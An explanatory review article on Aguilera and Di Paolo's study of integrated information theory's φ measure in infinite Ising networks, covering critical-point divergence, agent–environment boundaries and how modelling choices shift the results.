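# Aguilera and Di Paolo on integrated information in the thermodynamic limit

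## Integrated information, Ising networks and critical points

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. It holds that a conscious experience is identical to a certain kind of causal structure in a physical system, and that the quantity of consciousness is the degree to which that structure is more than its parts taken separately. In principle, anyone with a complete description of a network could use the theory's formula to calculate how conscious it is. In practice, the calculation requires so much computation that it is feasible only for networks of up to about a dozen units, and a human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

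In *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit*, published in *Neural Networks* in March 2019, Aguilera and Di Paolo studied how integration changes as a system grows, and whether a larger system should be expected to hold together more or less easily than a smaller one. They modified one of the theory's measures and calculated it for a network with infinitely many units. They found that it grows without bound at certain critical points. Miguel Aguilera was then at the University of the Basque Country and the University of Zaragoza, and Ezequiel Di Paolo was at the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque and the University of Sussex.

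Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) had already used the same model in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* to ask what makes a living thing a unit distinct from its surroundings. In the 2019 paper they treat integration as a general feature of biological and neural organisation, and consciousness is not their main concern. When Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018) first posted *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* as a preprint, they described their quantities in the abstract as "measures of information integration". In the journal version they wrote "modified measures", which is an accurate and important qualification.

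### φ and Φ in IIT 3.0

They started from IIT 3.0, the version of the theory that Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) later replaced several of its definitions in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. The theory's guiding idea is that information counts only if it makes a difference to the system itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates this with a digital camera. The sensor holds a detailed picture for whoever looks at the photograph, but its light detectors don't influence one another, so together they integrate no information.

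To quantify this, IIT starts with a set of units that are each on or off, with a known rule for how each responds to its inputs. It calls any subset of these units a mechanism. The mechanism's current state narrows down what the units could have been doing one step earlier. If every past state is treated as equally likely beforehand, the resulting probability distribution over past states is the mechanism's cause repertoire. Its effect repertoire is the corresponding distribution over states one step later. The units whose past or future a repertoire describes are its purview.

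Suppose unit A is an AND gate with three inputs, B, C and D. If A is on, all three inputs must have been on one step earlier, so the cause repertoire gives all the probability to one of their eight possible past states. If A is off, the repertoire excludes only that state and spreads the probability evenly over the other seven, so A being off is much less informative.

IIT then partitions the system, cutting connections by replacing their signals with random noise. If the line from D to A carries noise, A being on still implies that B and C were on, but D could have been on or off. IIT 3.0 compares the intact and cut distributions with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The work of moving probability between two states is the amount moved times the number of units in which the states differ. Here half the probability has to move to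 a state that differs in one unit, so the distance is 0.5. With noise on two of the lines the distance is 1, and with noise on all three it is 1.5.

IIT scores a mechanism by the cut that changes its probability distribution least, called the minimum information partition (MIP), on the reasoning that a whole is only as unified as the weakest connection between its parts. For the AND gate, the MIP cuts one input, and integrated information on the cause side is 0.5 when A is on. When A is off, the same cut changes the distribution by only 1/14, or about 0.07. Integrated information therefore depends on the mechanism's current state as well as its wiring.

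Applying the same procedure to the future gives an effect value. The mechanism's φ ("small phi") is the smaller of its highest cause value and its highest effect value across all purviews. If nothing in the network receives A's output, A's φ is zero, however much an outside observer could learn from A.

Two conventions about the rest of the network matter a great deal later. Units inside the system under study but outside the mechanism count as independent noise, while units outside the system stay fixed in their actual states.

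Φ ("big phi") is defined for a whole system, and calculating it requires a second round of cutting. We first calculate φ for every subset of the system's units. Each subset with φ above zero contributes what IIT calls a concept, which consists of its cause and effect repertoires and its φ. We then put noise on all the connections from one part of the system to the rest, in that direction only, recalculate every concept, and measure how far the whole collection has shifted. Φ is the shift under the least damaging cut. The standard worked example is a network of three gates, an OR, an AND and an XOR. Six of its seven possible mechanisms have positive φ. The least damaging cut runs from the first two gates to the third and destroys four of the six concepts, giving a Φ of 1.92. Among overlapping candidate systems, only the one with the highest Φ counts as conscious.

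In their 2019 paper, Aguilera and Di Paolo compute φ but not Φ. They explain in an appendix that their network is so uniform that all its mechanisms behave alike, so they saw little need to compute the second level, Φ. That may be a sensible simplification, but Φ is the quantity that IIT equates with the amount of consciousness.

### Why exact calculation stops so early

A network of n on/off units has 2ⁿ states and nearly as many mechanisms. Each mechanism has a similar number of possible purviews, each purview has many partitions, and the search for Φ repeats the work for every cut of every candidate system. Mayner, Marshall, Albantakis and colleagues (2018) introduced the standard software in *PyPhi*, where they put the total computation at n × 53ⁿ and the practical limit at ten to twelve units. On a machine with 32 processor cores, finding the dominant system took about a second for a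 ring of three gates, 16 seconds for five, and two and three-quarter hours for seven, about six hundred times as long as for five.

Exact calculation of Φ is still feasible only for small networks. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, restricted their exact calculations to networks of four and five units, and Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that nobody has computed the IIT algorithm on any real physical system. For some special networks, a proof can replace brute-force computation. Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, established a lower bound on Φ, in its IIT 4.0 form, for rings of on/off units that follow a parity rule in which a unit switches on if an odd number of three units (itself and the next two clockwise) were on a step earlier. At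 forty units the bound is 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. Aguilera and Di Paolo took a similar approach, choosing a network so regular that most of the computation is unnecessary.

### A network that reduces to one number

Physicists devised the Ising model to describe magnets, as a collection of tiny units that each point up or down and tend to line up with one another. Neuroscientists have borrowed it for populations of neurons. In the kinetic version, time moves in steps and all units update together. Each unit sᵢ takes the value +1 or −1, with a probability that depends on the state of the network one step before:

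p(sᵢ(t) | s(t−1)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 sᵢ(t) hᵢ(t)))

hᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ(t−1)

Here hᵢ is the unit's total input and the couplings Jᵢⱼ are the strengths of its connections. The general model adds an outside push on each unit, which Aguilera and Di Paolo set to zero, and a temperature, which they set to one. With zero input a unit is as likely to be +1 as −1. With an input of 0.5 it is +1 about 73% of the time, and with an input of 1 about 88%. The model suits IIT 3.0, which requires that the next state depend only on the present one and that the units' next values be independent of each other given the present state.

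The simplest case has a single region in which every unit influences every other equally. Each connection has strength J/N, where N is the number of units, so every unit receives the same input, J times the network's average value m, which physicists call the mean field. Each unit's average value is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which equals tanh(Jm), a curve that rises steeply near zero and flattens out towards 1.

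In a finite network the actual average scatters around that figure by something like 1/√N, which is a tenth for a hundred units and a thousandth for a million. In the thermodynamic limit, where N goes to infinity, the scatter vanishes. The individual units remain random, but their average follows an exact rule:

m(t) = tanh(J m(t−1))

One number has replaced 2ᴺ states, and a pocket calculator is enough to follow the network.

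What happens next depends on J. If m starts at 0.5 and J = 0.9, the average falls to 0.42, then 0.36, then 0.32, and continues towards zero. It falls towards zero whenever J is below 1, because tanh(x) is smaller than x for positive x, so every update shrinks the average. The average stays constant only at m = 0, where half the units are up and half are down.

Above J = 1, an average of zero is unstable. A small average grows at each update, because near zero tanh(Jm) is roughly Jm and J is larger than 1. The growth stops because the tanh curve flattens at larger m. At J = 1.1 the average settles at about +0.50 or −0.50, depending on which side of zero it started, and at J = 1.5 it settles at about ±0.86. The network is then ordered, meaning that most of its units share the same state and that majority persists.

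### What happens at J = 1

The network changes from disorder to order at J = 1, its critical point. Strictly speaking, only an infinite network has a critical point. In a finite network the change is smooth, and the sign of criticality is a response that gets sharper as the network grows.

Two properties of the critical point matter for what follows. The first is susceptibility, which is how strongly the average state responds to a small change in a parameter. Raising J from 1.50 to 1.51 changes the resting value of m by less than 0.004, while raising it from 1.00 to 1.01 takes m from zero to about 0.17. As J falls towards 1 from above, the slope of m against J goes to infinity. On the disordered side, the slope is zero because m stays at zero.

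The other property is critical slowing down, which means that the closer a network is to its critical point, the longer it takes to recover from a disturbance. If a disturbance pushes the average to 0.1, the average takes one update to fall below half of that at J = 0.5, seven at J = 0.9, about sixty at J = 0.99, and about 450 at J = 1 exactly. This is awkward for IIT 3.0, whose calculations cover only one step back and one step ahead, because near the critical point very little of a disturbance's effect will have occurred after one step.

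For most networks, nobody knows beforehand which of two designs should score higher on a measure of integration, so it is hard to tell whether the measure is correct. Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, argues that uniform networks with a transition between order and disorder are an exception, which is the reason to use one here. Their units act randomly and separately deep in the disordered phase and are rigidly coordinated deep in the ordered phase. At the boundary, small local bursts of activity occur alongside avalanches that sweep through the whole network, and recordings suggest that brains show something similar. If integration means many different parts acting as one whole, the boundary seems the obvious place to find it.

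IIT's developers have since moved some way towards this picture. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) revised the theory's system-level measure so that a perfectly deterministic system scores zero, as a perfectly random one does. For a single unit that keeps its present state with probability p, the score is zero at p = 0.5 and p = 1 and peaks at about p = 0.74. They connect this balance to the idea that brains operate near criticality. The connection is looser than it sounds, because their calculations concern how predictable state transitions are in systems of one to six units, and systems that small have no phase transition.

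Aguilera also concedes a more basic reason for caution. IIT is about causes, meaning what a mechanism's present state implies for possible past and future states. Avalanches and long-range correlations describe how a network behaves when left to run, and they do not by themselves imply that φ is highest at J = 1. Aguilera instead makes two weaker claims, that the critical point separates two different modes of operation and that the network is most sensitive to outside disturbance there.

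The second claim seems stronger, because φ measures the response to a disturbance. Cutting one unit's connections in a network of N units weakens the overall coupling by about one part in N, and near J = 1 a tiny change in coupling can shift the average of the entire network. If a measure based on cuts doesn't detect this effect, that at least needs an explanation.

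## How φ grows without bound at critical points, and where a system ends

Aguilera and Di Paolo built a version of φ that does detect this sensitivity. They kept IIT 3.0's basic method of noisy cuts but changed most of the other settings, partly to make an infinite network tractable and partly because they thought the original settings gave wrong answers for large systems.

| Setting | IIT 3.0 | Modified φ |
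|---|---|---|
| Direction | The smaller of the cause and effect values | Effects only |
| Time span | One update | Any number of updates, τ |
| Noise on cut connections | At the one update considered | At every update up to τ |
| Units outside the mechanism | Noise if inside the system, frozen if outside it | Run normally |
| Purview | Whichever units give the highest φ | The same units as the mechanism |
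| Distance measured over | The purview | Every unit in the network |
| System level | Φ, from all the mechanisms together | Not computed |

Some of these changes are conveniences. Fixing the purview matters little when all units are alike, although Aguilera and Di Paolo concede that it could matter a lot in other systems. The time span, the repeated noise and the treatment of outside units matter more, because the peak at J = 1 moves or disappears without them.

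### From one cut to a susceptibility

The one-region network has N² connections of equal strength. When the whole network is the mechanism, the least damaging cut is therefore the one that severs the fewest connections. Isolating a single unit severs only N, while splitting the network into halves severs N²/2.

Noise can isolate a unit through either its outputs or its inputs. Noise on its outputs removes one part in N of every unit's input. Noise on its inputs reduces the unit's own average to zero, which has the same effect on the rest of the network but adds the loss of that average. The MIP therefore puts noise on the outputs of one unit.

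Noise is −1 as often as +1, so on average it contributes nothing. In an infinite network followed for more than one update, the cut is equivalent to deleting the unit's outgoing connections. The whole apparatus of partitions reduces to a tiny weakening of the coupling:

J → J(1 − 1/N)

The distance between the intact and cut networks also simplifies. The units are independent of one another once the mean field is known, so their individual distances add up. If a unit's average falls from m to m_cut, half of that difference has to move as probability from +1 to −1. This gives

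φ = ½ N |m − m_cut|

The fall in m is proportional to 1/N and there are N units, so the two factors cancel and φ approaches a finite number as N goes to infinity:

φ = ½ |dm/dx| at x = 0, with coupling J(1 − x)

Near the critical point, φ becomes large because the effect of the cut accumulates over many updates. At J = 1.01 the network rests at an average of about 0.17, and one update after the cut, φ is only 0.08. Because of critical slowing down, about 98% of that shift carries over to the next update, and the noise adds another 0.08. φ keeps growing this way until it levels off at about 4.3. In the more ordered network at J = 1.5, the first update gives 0.17, twice as much, but only 39% of it carries over. φ therefore levels off at 0.28, about a fifteenth of the near-critical value.

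For an unlimited time span, Aguilera and Di Paolo derived a formula by approximating the tanh curve near zero, which gives a resting average of √(3(J − 1)/J³). Differentiating that gives

φ ≈ ½ · |√3(2J − 3) / (2√(J³(J − 1)))|

As J falls towards 1, the denominator goes to zero and φ goes to infinity. The formula gives about 4.2 at J = 1.01 and about 43 at J = 1.0001, so getting a hundred times closer to the critical point makes φ about ten times larger. The formula is reliable only near J = 1. At J = 1.5 it gives zero, but the exact answer is 0.28.

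Since this φ is a derivative of the network's average, Aguilera and Di Paolo interpret it as the network's susceptibility to its own least damaging partition. They build on this idea in *Critical integration in neural and cognitive systems* (2021), where they propose that criticality should mean a system's susceptibility to changes in its own integration. Their proposal responds to a dispute over power laws, statistical patterns that look alike across many scales. Psychologists and neuroscientists often take these patterns as evidence that a brain is near a critical point, but critics reply that the patterns don't show how a particular system is organised or what makes it cognitive.

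### What the divergence does and doesn't imply

Below J = 1, φ is exactly zero in the infinite network because the average is zero and stays there when the coupling is slightly weakened. This seems odd for a nearly critical network at J = 0.99. In the published review record of Aguilera's follow-up, an anonymous referee pointed out that the infinite model shows integration on only one side of the critical point, and asked whether a measure should be expected to show it on both. Aguilera replied that the zero is a feature of the infinite network, whose units behave independently until J reaches 1, and not a fault in the measure. In a finite network, the units are never quite independent, and φ is above zero on both sides. That seems mathematically right to me, but it also means that the infinite model is a poor guide to large finite networks just below the transition.

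For mechanisms that cover only part of the network, φ also diverges at J = 1 but is smaller. Isolating a unit from half of the network cuts half as many connections as isolating it from the whole network, and near the critical point φ is about half as large. Aguilera and Di Paolo take the full network's higher φ as a sign that it is irreducible.

Away from the critical point, φ stays finite however many units there are. Aguilera and Di Paolo infer that a network whose integration must keep growing with its size has to sit near a critical point. In their 2018 paper on autonomy, they made the stronger claim that a system might need to be near a critical point to maintain its integration per unit. The mean-field rule doesn't support this for large finite networks. A one-unit cut has its largest effect when it lowers J from just above 1 to 1, which takes the average from about √(3/N) to zero.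 φ is then about ½√(3N), or roughly 870 for a million units. φ grows with N, but φ per unit shrinks towards zero, and random scatter in a finite network should reduce both further.

Even the weaker claim depends on the kind of network. Here every connection has strength J/N, so each unit has less influence as the network grows, and only the extreme sensitivity at J = 1 compensates for that weakening influence. In the parity rings that Mayeux analysed, each unit has three inputs however long the ring is, and integrated information grows without limit without being tuned to a critical point. That result concerns the system-level Φ of IIT 4.0, so the two quantities are not directly comparable, but it counts against treating criticality as a general requirement for large integrated systems.

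### An agent and its environment

The second model has two regions of equal size. Region A, the agent, has connections among its own units with strength Jr. Region E, the environment, has none, and connections of strength Jc run in both directions between the two. Their averages follow

m_A(t+1) = tanh(½(Jr m_A(t) + Jc m_E(t)))

m_E(t+1) = tanh(Jc m_A(t))

The agent's activity returns to it by two routes. One is direct, with strength Jr. The other goes out to the environment and back, with strength Jc × Jc. For small averages tanh(x) is roughly x, so the activity exactly sustains itself when

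Jr + Jc² = 2

This is the critical line. Aguilera and Di Paolo then compared φ for two mechanisms, the agent alone (A) and the agent with its environment (AE), and treated the one with the higher φ as the dominant unit. The environment alone has a φ of zero, because its units don't influence one another.

For A, the only candidate for the MIP isolates one agent unit from the rest of the agent, which weakens the direct route. For AE, isolating an agent unit would weaken both routes, while isolating an environment unit weakens only the route through the environment, so the MIP isolates an environment unit. Near the critical line, each φ is proportional to the strength of the route that its cut weakens:

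φ_A / φ_AE = Jr / Jc²

At Jc = 0.8, the critical line is at Jr = 1.36 and the ratio is 1.36/0.64, or about 2.1, so the agent dominates. At Jc = 1.2, the line is at Jr = 0.56 and the ratio is 0.56/1.44, or about 0.39, so the joint system dominates. Dominance switches at Jc = 1, where the two routes are equally strong.

Aguilera and Di Paolo describe this as a difference in the "speed" of divergence, which is a little misleading. In their formulas, both values grow as (Jr + Jc² − 2) to the power −1/2, and only the constants in front differ. At Jc = 0.8, the agent's φ stays about twice that of the joint system as the network gets very close to the critical line. If the exponents had differed, the ratio between the two values would have grown without limit, and the boundary would have been much more clear-cut.

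It is sensible that a region counts as a unit in its own right if it influences itself more strongly directly than through its surroundings. In this model, though, comparing Jr with Jc² gives the same result without calculating φ. The measure would be useful in networks where the direct and indirect influences are harder to compare.

In the 2018 autonomy paper, Aguilera and Di Paolo modeled a slightly more complex agent, with a sensor region and a motor region. Influence ran from the environment to the sensor region, then to the motor region and back to the environment, with a feedback connection from motor to sensor. Units within each of the three regions were also connected. The results were similar. At the critical point, the agent dominated for Jc = 0.8 and the whole loop dominated for Jc = 1.2. The agent dominated over a slightly wider range than in the simpler model, which they tentatively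 attributed to the greater asymmetry between agent and environment.

### An agent that stays critical in different environments

In both of these models, a change in Jc moves the network off its critical point unless Jr changes to compensate. A living thing's surroundings can change, so Aguilera and Di Paolo looked for an agent that would keep its integration across a range of environments. They gave it two regions, A and B, and an environment with a self-coupling of 1. The environment connects to each region in both directions with strength Jc.

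A genetic algorithm followed by a local search then adjusted the agent's four internal couplings to maximise φ for A and B together. The search used five environments, listed in the preprint as Jc = 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A candidate agent scored zero if either region alone had a higher φ than the pair. In the resulting agent, each region weakly excites itself (couplings of about 0.10 and 0.14) and strongly inhibits the other (about −0.86 and −0.90). Its φ diverges for Jc from about −1.21 to 1.21, a much wider range than the search used, and still diverges when the environment's self-coupling changes. The earlier models had isolated critical points, whereas this one has what Aguilera and Di Paolo call a critical surface. They compare it to the "regions of viability" within which an organism can preserve itself.

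The fitted couplings suggest how this could work. If A goes up while B goes down by the same amount, self-excitation and the other region's inhibition both push each region in the direction it has already moved. The strengths of these two effects add up to about 1 for each region (0.10 + 0.86 and 0.14 + 0.90), so the difference between A and B neither grows nor fades, which is the condition for criticality. The environment pushes both regions equally, so it hardly affects that difference.

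This explanation requires the agent's internal inputs to add up without rescaling, but the journal's equation divides each region's total input by three. With that division and the couplings as printed, all activity dies out in each of the five environments, and φ would be zero. The preprint's equation doesn't include the division. The idea of a self-regulating agent may well still hold, but the exact range of ±1.21 needs to be recalculated before anyone relies on it.

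Another problem is that Aguilera and Di Paolo tested only two candidates for the pair's MIP, the cuts that isolate one unit of A or one unit of B. Aguilera's follow-up justifies this kind of shortcut near the thermodynamic limit, but only if all couplings are positive. Cutting any connection then weakens the network in the same direction, so a larger cut does more damage. With inhibitory couplings, the effects of cutting different connections can cancel, and a large cut might do less damage than a small one. Because φ is the minimum over all cuts, the reported values are only upper bounds, and an untested cut with a finite effect would remove the divergence.

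The shortcut might still hold, but the proof doesn't apply to this agent, even if we swap the meanings of +1 and −1 for the units of B. The swap turns the inhibition between A and B into excitation, which makes all the agent's internal couplings positive. However, the environment then excites one region and inhibits the other.

### The boundary depends on the size of the network

These boundaries are all for infinite networks. Aguilera also checked the simpler agent–environment model at finite sizes, from 8 to 128 units split equally between the two regions. These calculations included the cause side of φ as well as the effect side, and their time span increased with network size, from 30 updates for 8 units to 70 for 128.

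At Jc = 0.8, the agent had a higher φ than the joint system at every size, as in the infinite network. At Jc = 1.2, the agent had the higher φ at 8 and 16 units, but the joint system did at 64 and 128, although the network's design differed only in the number of units.

This is a serious problem for finding a system's boundary by exact calculation, which is practical only up to ten to twelve units. In that range, the small network gives the opposite answer to the large one. Researchers who simplify a brain recording to a handful of on/off variables could therefore draw the boundary in the wrong place even if their arithmetic is correct. Aguilera concludes that how φ changes with size may be more informative than its value in any small model. Aguilera and Di Paolo had already argued the same for brains, proposing to compare how integration diverges in different modules and to put less weight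 on specific values of φ.

The advice is good where it can be followed, but finding a trend with size requires a rule for how the system grows. In these models, each connection gets weaker as units are added, which keeps the total coupling constant. If the connections kept their strength, the total coupling would rise with N and the network would pass through its critical point at one particular size. A real brain has only one set of connections and no given rule for enlarging it, so researchers would have to choose the rule themselves, and the boundary could depend on their choice.

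Aguilera and Di Paolo call the relative divergence of system and environment a robust finding and suggest it is a general trend in large complex systems. Their evidence comes from a few networks with at most three regions. They acknowledge that units within a region are identical, which is not true of any biological network. They expect more varied networks to have extended critical regions too, though they had not verified this. They also studied only networks that settle into a steady state. They say the same method could in principle handle cyclic or chaotic activity, but the results could be harder to interpret.

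## Modelling choices that move or remove the peak

The divergence at J = 1 depends on settings that Aguilera and Di Paolo changed. In Appendix B of their 2019 paper, they tested two of these changes, how long the noise lasts and what the units outside the mechanism do. Aguilera's follow-up repeated those tests in finite networks and also tested the assumed past states, the distance measure and the step from φ to Φ. Going back to IIT 3.0's approach for the noise, the outside units or the past states is enough to shift or remove the peak.

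### Noise once or at every update

IIT 3.0 is defined over a single update, so it doesn't need to specify how long a cut lasts. For longer spans, Aguilera considers it natural to apply noise to the cut connections only at the first update and then let them work normally again, and calls this initial noise injection. Continuous noise injection applies the noise at every update up to τ.

Aguilera compared initial noise with continuous noise in a one-region network of 256 units, over spans (τ) of 1 to 16 updates. With initial noise, φ always peaked on the ordered side of J = 1. As τ grew, the peak moved towards J = 1 but shrank towards zero. With continuous noise, φ rose as J approached 1 from either side, and its value near J = 1 grew with τ.

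The mean-field equation explains both patterns. Close to the resting average m, each update multiplies a small disturbance by a = J(1 − m²), the slope of the tanh curve at that point. If the cut produces a value φ₁ after one update, initial noise leaves φ₁ × a^(τ−1) after τ updates. Continuous noise adds a fresh φ₁ at every update, as described earlier, for a total of

φ₁(1 + a + a² + … + a^(τ−1)), which approaches φ₁/(1 − a)

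Aguilera and Di Paolo remark that, "curiously", adding up the initial-noise values for every span up to τ gives the same result as continuous noise. This must happen in an infinite network, because each dose of noise is so small that the effects add.

The table applies these formulas, with φ₁ = ½Jm(1 − m²), to a nearly critical network and to one at J = 1.19, where the one-update value is highest. The numbers follow from the paper's equations, but the paper does not report them.

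| | J = 1.01 | J = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a disturbance that survives each update (a) | 98% | 69% |
| φ after one update | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| φ after 16 updates, initial noise | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| φ after 16 updates, continuous noise | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| φ in the long run, continuous noise | 4.26 | 0.73 |

The 2019 paper's approximation holds only for τ above 1, so the one-update values are best read as the first term of the series.

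The nearly critical network's φ starts well below the other network's and ends almost six times as large. It also becomes the larger of the two under initial noise, from the fourth update on, but by then both values are shrinking. For long spans, the initial-noise peak is at about J = 1 + 1/(4τ), with a height of about 0.26/√τ. Aguilera concludes that initial noise can't characterise the transition. That seems too strong for the infinite network, since the peak's location still converges on J = 1, but a large φ there does require continuous noise.

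One of the follow-up's three anonymous referees asked why the time span should be infinite. The referee expected φ to fall with time, because a mechanism's causal influence should become diluted. Aguilera replied that the problem was interesting but not easy to solve. Critical dynamics unfold over such long times that only an infinite span captures them completely. The drawback of continuous noise is that influence no longer gets diluted.

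Continuous noise creates a serious problem for IIT, because the theory's exclusion axiom implies that only the timescale with the highest integrated information counts. With this noise, every term in the series is positive when J is above 1, so φ keeps rising with τ and no finite timescale maximizes it.

### Units outside the mechanism

Aguilera used a mechanism covering three-quarters of a one-region network to compare IIT 3.0's two treatments of outside units, noise and freezing, with letting those units run normally.

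When the outside units run normally, φ still diverges at J = 1. When they are noise, their average is zero, so the mechanism has only its own activity to sustain it:

m = tanh(¾Jm)

The critical point is now at J = 4/3, where ¾J = 1. For a mechanism covering half the network it would be at J = 2, so each size of mechanism has its own critical point. At J = 4/3 the real network is well into its ordered phase, with about 89% of its units in the same state and only weak fluctuations, so the divergence occurs in a network that exists only in the calculation. This is probably the best objection to IIT 3.0's settings, because it holds even if φ has no particular reason to peak at criticality.

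Freezing the outside units removes the divergence. The frozen units act as a constant push towards the side the network already favours, and a disturbance can no longer spread to them and return. At J = 1.01, the mean-field equations give the mechanism a long-run φ of about 3.2 if the outside units run normally and 0.24 if they are frozen. With the outside units frozen, φ peaks at about 0.41, near J = 1.08, and falls to zero at J = 1.

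However, freezing the outside units does this damage only over long spans. The network's state after one update depends on the outside units' current states, so it makes no difference whether they stay frozen afterwards. IIT 3.0 uses frozen units for only a single update, so on the effect side they are harmless unless they are combined with a longer span than the theory uses. Noise, by contrast, changes the mechanism's input from the first update.

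### The assumed past states

The 2019 paper computed only effects. Computing causes too requires inferring the past from the present with Bayes' rule. This needs a prior, which is the probability assigned to each past state before considering the present one. IIT 3.0 uses a uniform prior, which gives all past states equal probability.

In a large network, a uniform prior puts nearly all its weight on states with about as many units up as down. But at J = 1.1, the network's average is usually near +0.5 or −0.5. For 256 units, a uniform prior assigns a total probability of well under one in a trillion to states at least that lopsided.

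With this prior, Aguilera found that cause-side φ was low around J = 1 and highest far into the ordered phase. IIT 3.0 takes the smaller of the cause and effect values, so the cause side would set the overall φ and the divergence would be lost. Aguilera then tried a stationary prior, which weights each state by how often the network visits it in the long run. With the stationary prior, the cause values were slightly lower than the effect values but followed them closely, and the divergence returned.

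A referee wondered whether the odd behaviour under a uniform prior came from Aguilera's own modifications. Aguilera answered that the behaviour already appears at τ = 1, where the calculation should match IIT 3.0. Aguilera had also written in the original manuscript that causes and effects should behave alike in a uniform network at rest. When two referees questioned this, Aguilera conceded that it was only an intuition and relied more on the failure to detect the critical point.

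The stationary prior also has a drawback. As Aguilera and Di Paolo explain, IIT characterises a system by its response to perturbations rather than its behaviour in regular conditions. The uniform prior fits that idea because it treats the past as if an experimenter had set the units at random. A stationary prior weights states by how often the system visits them, so two mechanisms with identical responses could get different scores. Someone who accepts IIT's reasons for using perturbations could reasonably keep the uniform prior and accept that φ doesn't peak at J = 1.

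### The distance between distributions

The settings that Aguilera and Di Paolo kept from IIT 3.0 include the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. Earlier versions of the theory and many practical measures instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities.

Aguilera compared the earth mover's distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in networks of 64 to 1,024 units, with continuous noise and a stationary prior. With the earth mover's distance, the peak in φ near J = 1 grew with network size. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, φ also peaked near the critical point, but the peak shrank as the network grew.

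The difference comes from how each measure treats small changes. The earth mover's distance adds up N shifts that are each proportional to 1/N, so the total doesn't depend on N. Kullback–Leibler depends on the square of each shift, so its total is proportional to 1/N. For the infinite network, Aguilera's formula amounts to

Kullback–Leibler φ ≈ (1/N) × 2φ²/(1 − m²)

where the φ on the right is the earth mover's version. Multiplying by N should therefore give a quantity that diverges at J = 1, and in the infinite model it does. In the finite networks, though, even the weighted value reached only a limited peak and did not diverge as N increased. Aguilera attributes the mismatch to symmetry breaking: an infinite network is stuck with whichever majority it has, while a finite one can switch between them.

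Ordinary Ising models show a similar contrast, with susceptibility diverging at the critical point and heat capacity only peaking. Aguilera links the earth mover's φ to susceptibility and the Kullback–Leibler φ to heat capacity, and leaves open whether such a simple network should have unlimited integration. The infinite-size formula also gives the wrong trend here for networks of a thousand units, so the method can mislead when applied to finite networks.

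### From φ to Φ

The first two versions of Aguilera's manuscript contained no calculation of Φ. A referee pointed out that Φ is IIT 3.0's main measure and that readers could dismiss the results without it. The referee also objected that the paper never took the minimum of the cause and effect values. The published article includes both the Φ calculation and the minimum.

Aguilera computed Φ for one-region networks of 8 to 128 units. It grew very rapidly with size at every value of J, because a network of N units has 2ᴺ − 1 mechanisms that can each contribute a concept. Aguilera therefore divided Φ by the number of mechanisms. This normalized Φ diverged at the critical point, faster than φ did. At 128 units, about 98% of Φ came from mechanisms split by the system-level cut, which reduced their φ to zero.

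Aguilera concludes that Φ behaves here like an amplified φ, and that IIT's second level of analysis needs a better justification. This supports leaving Φ out for a uniform network, as in the 2019 paper, although Aguilera accepts that sparse or varied networks could be different. Aguilera also uses a modified Φ, calculated with continuous noise, a stationary prior and outside units that run normally.

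The division matters as well, because IIT 3.0 doesn't divide Φ by anything. Adding ten units multiplies the number of mechanisms by about a thousand, however far the network is from its critical point. Undivided Φ could therefore grow as units are added, even if the network isn't critical.

### Should φ peak at the critical point?

Aguilera judges most of these choices by whether φ peaks at the critical point, J = 1. A referee responded to the first manuscript's criticism that cause-side φ does not peak there by asking, "What's the argument behind this being necessary?" Aguilera replied that away from the critical point, an Ising model's correlations and energy fluctuations are very small and tend to zero as the network grows, so φ can be significantly high only near that point.

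In *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), which Aguilera cites, the physicist Max Tegmark reasons similarly about a square grid of 2,500 magnetic units that tend to align with their neighbours. At very high temperatures the units are independent and integration is zero. At very low temperatures they all point the same way and integration is one bit. In between, when aligned patches are a few units wide, integration is on the order of 50 bits. Tegmark speculates that the conscious part of the brain may be close to such a transition. But in this example, the integration comes from correlations between units.

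Correlation is a poor guide to causal dependence here. At J = 3, nearly every unit in Aguilera and Di Paolo's network shares the same state and fluctuations are tiny, yet the units keep one another in that state. If we replaced all their inputs with noise, their average state would fall from 0.99 to zero in one update. That network could reasonably count as highly integrated under a theory of causes. Aguilera doesn't claim in the published article that φ must be highest at J = 1.

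Aguilera and Di Paolo's argument also risks being circular. They call the divergences that arise from noisy outside units "spurious" because these occur away from the critical point, then infer from their modified φ that networks must sit near critical points to keep their integration as they grow. If the critical point is the standard for choosing the measure, the measure's peak there can't also be evidence that critical networks are the most integrated. The tests do establish that φ can change drastically with settings that look like technical details, which is a narrower but still useful result.

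The referee who had asked for Φ was more positive by the third round and called the results "somewhat supportive of IIT", because the theory captures the critical point under sensible assumptions. The referee thought it was always a straw man to expect a measure built for small networks of logic gates to work identically in every kind of system. Aguilera responded by adding a paragraph that presents the models as a possible benchmark and the changes as suggestions for future versions of IIT. Choosing assumptions case by case is a problem because researchers need to know in advance which ones suit a given system. They could check their choices against a known critical point in the Ising model, but they have no equivalent check for a brain.

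### Evidence from other models

Studies of other networks also link integrated information to criticality, but they differ in what they measured. In *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks*, Kim and Lee (2019) simulated 78 regions of the human cortex as coupled oscillators, wired according to brain scans. They increased the coupling from zero until the regions were highly synchronised, and measured criticality by how much the overall synchrony varied over time. Integrated information and criticality peaked at about the same intermediate coupling.

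Kim and Lee also reanalysed electrical recordings from the scalps of seven volunteers given the anaesthetic sevoflurane. Both quantities were higher when the volunteers were awake than when they had stopped responding to a command to squeeze a hand. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the sample is small and that an unresponsive person may still be conscious.

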